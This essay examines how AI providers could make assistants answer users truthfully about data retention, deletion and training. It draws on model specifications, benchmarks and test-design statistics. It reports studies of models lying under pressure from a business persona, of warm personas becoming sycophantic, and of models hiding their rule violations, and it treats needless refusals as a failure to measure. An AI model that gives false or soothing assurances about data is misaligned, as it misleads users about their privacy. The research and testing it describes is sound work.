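OpenAI's Model Spec is a public document that sets out how the company wants its models to behave. OpenAI published a new version on October 29, 2026, with the announcement *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*. One of the new version's five core values is honesty and transparency, which Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) describes as being truthful about what the model knows, does and is uncertain about.

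The new version of OpenAI's Model Spec also comes close to having a rule about data. *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that a model must not claim to have saved, deleted or forgotten something unless it knows this is true. The model should also give full and correct answers about how it used earlier conversations and other context. Following this rule would prevent some false answers, such as "I've deleted that" when the model has merely removed a chat from view. But it wouldn't enable many true ones, because the rule doesn't include facts such as how long data is retained or whether employees read chats.

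OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) lists truthfulness among the defaults that only an explicit instruction can override. The company ranks instructions by authority, from its own root rules down through its system-level rules, instructions from developers who build on its models, users' instructions, and loose guidelines. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the October version with its predecessor and found the ranking essentially unchanged.

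An instruction to play a warm therapist is not an explicit instruction to misstate who can read the chat, so a model following OpenAI's rules should keep the persona and still answer truthfully. But developers outrank users, and a developer could explicitly tell the model to say that chats are private. The main obstacle to such an instruction would be the root rules in OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which include a requirement not to violate laws. That requirement helps only if the model can tell that the assurance is false and that giving it would be illegal.

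OpenAI has made a stronger promise about ChatGPT itself, which is never to use system messages to intentionally compromise objectivity or related principles. It encourages but doesn't require other companies that build on its models to follow its commitments for ChatGPT.

Under the stricter rule in *Claude's Constitution* (2026), Anthropic's model, Claude, should basically never lie to or actively deceive anyone it interacts with. Businesses that deploy Claude may give it a persona or have it decline to discuss certain subjects, but they may not turn it against users. Whatever a business instructs, Claude should refuse to help with clearly illegal actions against users, including unauthorised data collection and violations of consumer protection law. If giving a false answer about data clearly counts as a deceptive practice, Claude therefore has an additional reason to refuse an instruction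 to give one.

Mowshowitz's *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution* quotes the constitution's rule that Claude should never deny being an AI to a user who sincerely wants to know, even while playing another character. The constitution has no matching rule for a user who sincerely wants to know who can read the conversation, although that user may have more to lose.

Anthropic also publishes the system prompts for its Claude apps. In the May 2025 prompt for Claude 4, it told the model to say it did not know the answers to questions about prices, message limits and other product details, and to refer people to the support site. This is a sensible way to avoid outdated answers, but another line in the prompt shows how easily a careful developer can mislead users about data. If someone was unhappy with a response, Claude was to explain that it could not retain or learn from the conversation,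 but that the user could press the thumbs-down button to send Anthropic feedback. That was accurate about the model, but a user could easily have understood it to mean that Anthropic kept nothing, even though pressing the button sent the company the conversation.

None of these documents proves how a model behaves. OpenAI acknowledges that its production models do not yet fully follow the Model Spec, and that the document describes the model, not the whole product, which also includes features such as memory. A provider could cite such rules as evidence of its intentions, but would need test results to show that they worked.

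### Teaching a model to abstain

A model without a source for a data retention period can guess or abstain, either by saying it doesn't know or by pointing the user to a source. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue that developers have been rewarding guesses. Most standard tests give a model one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". Even a guess with a 10% chance of being right therefore scores better on average than abstaining, so developers who want high scores end up with models that guess.

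They propose telling the model how confident it needs to be and penalising errors accordingly. If the required confidence is *t*, a correct answer earns 1 point, an abstention earns 0 and a wrong answer loses *t*/(1 − *t*) points. A model whose answer has probability *p* of being right then expects to score

*p* − (1 − *p*) × *t*/(1 − *t*),

which is above zero only if *p* is greater than *t*. Suppose that the threshold is 90%, so an error costs 9 points, and that the model is 60% sure its provider deletes chats after 30 days. Answering would earn it 0.6 − 0.4 × 9 = −3 points on average, so it should abstain. On an ordinary test, the same guess would earn 0.6.

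When OpenAI announced the paper, it compared two of its models on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. The older model, o4-mini, abstained on 1% of them, answered 24% correctly and got 75% wrong. GPT-5-thinking-mini abstained on 52%, answered 22% correctly and got 26% wrong. The newer model looks slightly worse on accuracy alone, though it gave about a third as many false answers.

Abstention training works well for an assistant that has no information about its provider's practices. It helps much less when the assistant's information is outdated, because a model can be confidently wrong. If its training text has hundreds of pages with the old retention period and none with the new one, the model may give the old period a 95% probability, clear the 90% threshold and answer. For abstention to work here, developers have to train the model to treat its provider's policies as subject to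 change, however often its training text repeats them.

Models have also had trouble recognising which questions they can't answer. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim, Chaudhuri and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 models on 20 sets of questions, including some with false premises, missing details or answers that had gone out of date. Additional training in step-by-step reasoning made models 24% worse at abstaining, on average. A carefully written system prompt helped but did not solve the problem. Newer models may do better, but a provider can't assume that a model that is good at mathematics will recognise that it has no information about a server.

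### Supplying the policy and the user's settings

The most direct remedy for missing information is for the provider's software to add it to the model's input when a user asks about data. The software can include a short policy text and the facts about that user's account that determine the answer.

| What the software supplies | Example | False answer it helps to prevent |
|---|---|---|
| Policy text with the date it took effect | "In force since October 8" | The old retention period |
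| Plan and region | Free account, Illinois | A rule that applies only to business customers |
| Current settings | Training off, memory on | The same answer for every user |
| Events in this conversation | The user clicked the feedback button | "We won't train on this chat" |
| Temporary exceptions | A court order to preserve deleted chats | An unqualified promise of deletion |

The software should look up the settings when the user asks, not when the conversation begins, because people change their settings partway through a chat. It also needs to supply the policy text again each time, because earlier text can be missing from the model's input. In very long ChatGPT conversations, for example, OpenAI drops part of the history, and users may not realise it.

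The policy text has to be specific about features. *One tap deletes a chatbot conversation* (Rojas, 2026) reports that, according to OpenAI's help pages, a memory summary based on a ChatGPT conversation can remain for 30 days after the user deletes the conversation. A user who deletes a chat and asks "Is it gone?" therefore needs an answer about both the chat and the summary. If the policy text covered only chats, the model would answer accurately about the chat but leave out the summary.

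Supplying the text prevents most errors that come from missing or outdated information, but the model may still misreport the text. Models that summarise privacy policies have sometimes added claims or softened unwelcome facts. A provider can reduce this risk by having its software recognise common questions about data and display an answer written by a person, with the user's own settings filled in. However, the software may recognise "How long do you keep my chats?" but miss "would my ex's lawyer be able to get hold of this?", which is also about retention and sharing.

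Account details are personal data too, so a provider that uses another company's model shouldn't send that company a user's full account record just to answer a question about training. One line stating that the user has opted out is enough.

### Making data questions override a persona

A character given the right policy text may still be more reassuring than accurate. In *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable and more sycophantic*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2025) retrained five models to respond more warmly, then tested them on tasks with known answers, such as factual questions and medical advice. The warmer versions had error rates 10 to 30 percentage points higher than the originals and were more likely to agree with a user's false belief, especially when the user expressed sadness.

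The study did not include questions about data storage, but a sad user who hopes the conversation is private is in much the same position. Its models were also trained to be warm, whereas most companies create a therapist character through instructions, which may have a smaller effect. Still, a provider that offers warm characters has good reason to test them separately from its default assistant.

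Anthropic's rule about sincere questions suggests how to train for this. A developer could write pairs of conversations with the same character but different questions. In one, a user playing a patient in a crime story asks, "Doctor, will you tell the police?", and the character answers in role. In the other, the user asks, "Who can actually read this chat?", and the model steps out of the role for a sentence or two to answer truthfully. The developer would reward the model for telling the two questions apart.

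Some questions will be ambiguous, such as "Is this just between us?" typed to a therapist character. The model should treat these as sincere, because stepping out of character unnecessarily only spoils a moment of fiction, while staying in character might persuade someone to reveal an addiction to a company that uses chats for advertising.

This training keeps a persona from determining the answer, but it doesn't give the model any facts. A model that drops its persona but doesn't have the policy text may still guess, though in a more serious tone.

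### Refusing instructions to give false assurances

A provider or one of its business customers might instruct an assistant to tell users something untrue. Ren, Agarwal, Mazeika and colleagues (2025) built a test for this kind of pressure in *The MASK Benchmark*. They first asked each model a question neutrally, several times, to establish what it would normally say was true. They then gave it a reason to say otherwise, for example by making it the publicist for a company with something to hide. They counted it as a lie if the model contradicted its neutral answer, but not if it gave the same wrong answer both times, as a misinformed model would.

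None of the 30 models tested was explicitly honest under pressure in more than 46% of cases, though the other cases included evasive answers as well as lies. Larger models were more accurate but not more honest. The models date from early 2025 or before, so the figures shouldn't be read as error rates for current ones. The test's design is still the right one for a provider to copy. A tester could supply an accurate retention period, check that the assistant states it, then add an instruction to keep users comfortable about privacy and ask again.

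Training can make models more honest. In *Evaluating honesty and lie detection techniques on a diverse suite of dishonest models*, Wang, Treutlein, Roger and colleagues (2025) tested several ways to increase honesty in models that lied in various settings. Two fairly simple methods worked best: further training on general examples of refusing to deceive, and prompts that encouraged honesty. Neither method requires providers to anticipate every possible instruction.

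A model can refuse to make a false claim only if something shows that the claim is false. If the policy text gives a retention period of three years and a developer adds "tell users we delete everything immediately", the model's input contains the conflict. If the developer writes only "we delete everything immediately", the model cannot check the claim, and distrusting every fact a business supplies about itself would make the model unhelpful. So this training addresses instructions to lie, but not false statements that the company presents as facts, whether by mistake or on purpose.

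Instructions to stay silent are harder to classify. A company can have legitimate reasons not to discuss its security measures, and an assistant that declines to answer has not said anything false. Training should probably allow refusals but not denials. A model told not to mention the user's location could reply that it can't discuss that and point to the settings page, but it should not say that it doesn't have the location.

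### Getting models to report their own errors

OpenAI has also tested a way to find false answers after the model has given them. In *Training LLMs for Honesty via Confessions*, Joglekar, Chen, Wu and colleagues (2025) trained a version of GPT-5 Thinking to add a separate report after its main answer, listing the instructions it was supposed to follow and stating whether it had followed them. They rewarded the report only for honesty. Admitting a violation did not lower the reward for the main answer, so the model had little to gain from hiding one.

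In tests designed to provoke misbehaviour, the average chance that the model broke an instruction and then failed to admit it was 4.4%. The remaining 95.6% includes cases where the model followed its instructions, so it is not the share of violations that the model confessed to.

For questions about data handling, a useful confession would be "I had no source for the retention period I gave". The provider's software could then withhold the answer or send it to staff for correction. If the confession comes after the user has read the answer and shared a secret, it mostly helps protect later users.

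Confessions help least when a model has no sign that anything is wrong. Joglekar and colleagues found that failures to confess came mostly from confusion, not an attempt to deceive. A model that states an outdated retention period with complete confidence has nothing to confess, as far as it can tell.

### Updating answers when the policy changes

Retraining is too slow to be the main way of correcting an answer about data, because a privacy policy can change overnight. OpenAI usually writes the Model Spec to describe behaviour zero to three months ahead of its current models, and warns that training may lag behind changes to the document.

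Retraining also leaves descriptions of the old policy in the training text. Mowshowitz points out a similar problem with Anthropic's constitution, which will end up in future models' training text along with the public discussion of it and can't be cleanly filtered out.

A provider should therefore update the policy text it supplies to the model on the day the policy changes, and use training to make the model rely on that text. It could train the model on imaginary policies, with a retention period of 45 days in one example, 400 days in another, and none given in a third. It would reward the model for repeating the period in the text or, when the text gives none, for declining to state one. After enough of these examples, the model has a general habit of following the supplied text, which still works when the policy changes.

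Users who have already received a wrong answer may have acted on it, and may still have it in their chat history. A provider that discovers a false answer could search for conversations that contain it and notify those users, but some users would object to having their chats scanned. The provider could instead show a notice to everyone who used the assistant during the affected period.

### Designing a test

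*Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) describes a test of how well OpenAI's models follow the Model Spec that could serve as a pattern. It has 596 prompts covering 225 specific points, each with a short description of what would count as compliance. Another model scores each response five times from 1 to 7, and the response passes if the middle score is 6 or 7. The pass rate was 72% for GPT-4o, 89% for GPT-5 Thinking, and 87% for the later GPT-5.4 Thinking.

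This test has fewer than three prompts for each point, so it can't find rare errors, and Guo and Wolfe call it a "low-resolution view". They also used simple, everyday requests rather than ones designed to cause mistakes. A test of data-handling answers would cover a much narrower subject in far more depth.

| What varies | Examples | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Question | Storage, deletion, training, human review, sharing, advertising, location, memory | 8 |
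| Account | Free, paid, business, teenager | 4 |
| Settings | Training on or off, memory on or off | 4 |
| Persona | Default assistant, friend, therapist | 3 |
| Language | English, Spanish and three others | 5 |

Multiplying these gives 8 × 4 × 4 × 3 × 5 = 1,920 combinations, though some won't exist in practice, such as a therapist persona for teenagers. With ten different wordings of each question, the full test would have 19,200 trials. The wordings should include leading questions such as "you delete this, right?", questions from distressed users, and questions that come after a long conversation about something else. A provider should write some of them from scratch in each language, because translated English questions would miss the ways people actually ask.

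Testers could compare each answer with the truth for that account and sort it into one of five groups:

- true and complete enough not to mislead
- false
- literally true but misleading, such as "I don't remember past chats" in reply to a question about storage
- a justified abstention, because the model did not have the information
- a needless refusal, because the supplied text contained the answer

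An answer can also be false by making data handling sound worse than it is. An assistant that says "we keep everything forever" when the company deletes chats after 30 days might discourage someone from seeking help, so the test should count that answer as false too.

An automated grader could do most of this if the tester gives it the correct answer for each account. Without those answers, the grader might make the same mistakes as the tested model and approve them. People should check a sample of the grades, including some for answers marked correct. Guo and Wolfe checked their grader with made-up responses that people had already labelled, and a provider could do the same with made-up false answers about retention. If the grader missed one in ten of these false answers, the provider would have to allow for that when reporting results.

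### What 3,000 correct answers would prove

Suppose that a provider runs 3,000 trials and finds no false answers. The true error rate could still be above zero, because rare errors may not have appeared. If the true rate is *p* and the trials are independent, the chance of seeing no failures is (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰⁰. Setting this equal to 5% gives the highest error rate that the result doesn't rule out with 95% confidence:

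(1 − *p*)³⁰⁰⁰ = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/3000) ≈ 0.001, or 0.1%.

A quick approximation of the upper limit is 3 divided by the number of trials. If that limit is 0.1%, an assistant that answers a million questions about data could give up to 1,000 false answers, though the real number may be far lower. A provider with this result could not truthfully claim to have shown that its assistant never misleads anyone.

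| Independent trials with no failures | 95% upper limit on the error rate | False answers per million questions, at most |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 10,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1,000 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 100 |
| 300,000 | 0.001% | 10 |

One failure in 3,000 trials would raise the limit to about 0.16%, and two would raise it to about 0.21%. A provider that finds a failure, corrects it and reruns only the failed question can't go back to claiming 0.1%. Because the correction changed the assistant, the provider needs to test it on a new set of questions, preferably ones that the people who made the correction haven't seen.

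The calculation depends heavily on the trials being independent, and repeated prompts are not. If a tester asks "Do you keep my chats?" 100 times on the same account, the model will give nearly the same answer each time, so the hundredth answer adds little information about how the model would respond to a different wording.

Suppose the 3,000 trials consisted of 30 wordings, each repeated 100 times. Statisticians often adjust for such repetition by dividing the number of trials by 1 + (*m* − 1)*r*, where *m* is the number of repeats and *r* measures how similar their answers are, from 0 for unrelated to 1 for identical. If *r* is 0.5, the divisor is 1 + 99 × 0.5 = 50.5, so the 3,000 trials count as about 59 independent ones, and the upper limit rises from 0.1% to about 5%. If all 100 repeats of each wording produce the same answer, the trials count as only 30, and the limit is about 9.5%.

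A provider that finds no failures can't calculate *r* for failures from its own results, so the cautious choice is to count wordings instead of trials. A few repeats of each wording are still worthwhile, because a model that answers correctly nine times out of ten has a problem that a single try would probably miss.

A good overall result can also hide failures in particular combinations. If the therapist persona gave false answers to every Spanish-speaking free user, this might affect only a handful of the 1,920 combinations. Ten trials without a false answer in one combination still leave an upper limit of about 26% on its rate of false answers. Testing every combination thoroughly would be expensive, so a provider should concentrate on those that many people use and those where a false answer would do the most harm, such as distressed users talking to therapist characters. It should also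 report results separately for each persona and language.

Results are valid only for the version the provider tested. A new model, a change to the system prompt or a new memory feature can alter the answers, so the provider should rerun at least part of the test after each change.

A standard that limits false answers about data handling should also limit needless refusals, so that a provider can't pass by training its assistant to avoid the subject. It could, for example, allow at most 5% needless refusals.

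### Records of reasonable care

To qualify for a safe harbour or seek leniency from an agency, a provider would need to show what it did before anyone complained. The most useful record would be a dated history of everything that determined the model's answer: the policy text, the system prompt, the model version and the settings the software supplied. An investigator could use this history to trace the source of a false answer.

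The provider should also keep its test questions and results, including the failures, and note who decided to launch the assistant despite them and why. A record of only successes would be less convincing than one that shows a 2% error rate in Portuguese, a correction four days later and a new test. For complaints, the provider should record when the first one arrived, when somebody confirmed the error and when the correction reached users. Staff need a way to recognise these complaints, since a message like "your bot lied to me" may end up in a queue for general feedback.

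To show that its assistant's statements about data are true, the provider usually doesn't need to keep users' conversations, which it might have promised to delete. It can keep test conversations, which contain no real person's secrets. For real conversations, it can record which version of the policy text the model received without saving what the user wrote. If a user complains, the provider can ask for permission to keep that exchange. The policy has to disclose these records too. Otherwise, the assistant's statement that the company keeps nothing after 30 days would be false.

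All of this assumes that the company knows what it does with data. If its policy sets a 30-day limit on keeping chats but an old backup keeps them for a year, a perfectly trained assistant will repeat the wrong figure to everyone who asks, and it will pass any test that grades answers against the policy. Better honesty training would make the error more consistent, because the model would no longer stray from the policy by accident. An honest assistant working from Amazon's records would have repeated the company's mistake about deleted location data.

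The provider therefore has to check its systems separately from its model. An engineer could create test accounts, type a unique, invented phrase into each one, and delete the chats. After the promised 30 days, the engineer would search for the phrases in the company's databases, backups, memory summaries, analytics tools and training files, and ask outside suppliers to search theirs. The test accounts should have different settings and be in different regions, as in the test of the assistant. If a phrase turns up, the provider must either fix the deletion or change what the assistant tells users. Until then, the assistant should not promise 30 days.
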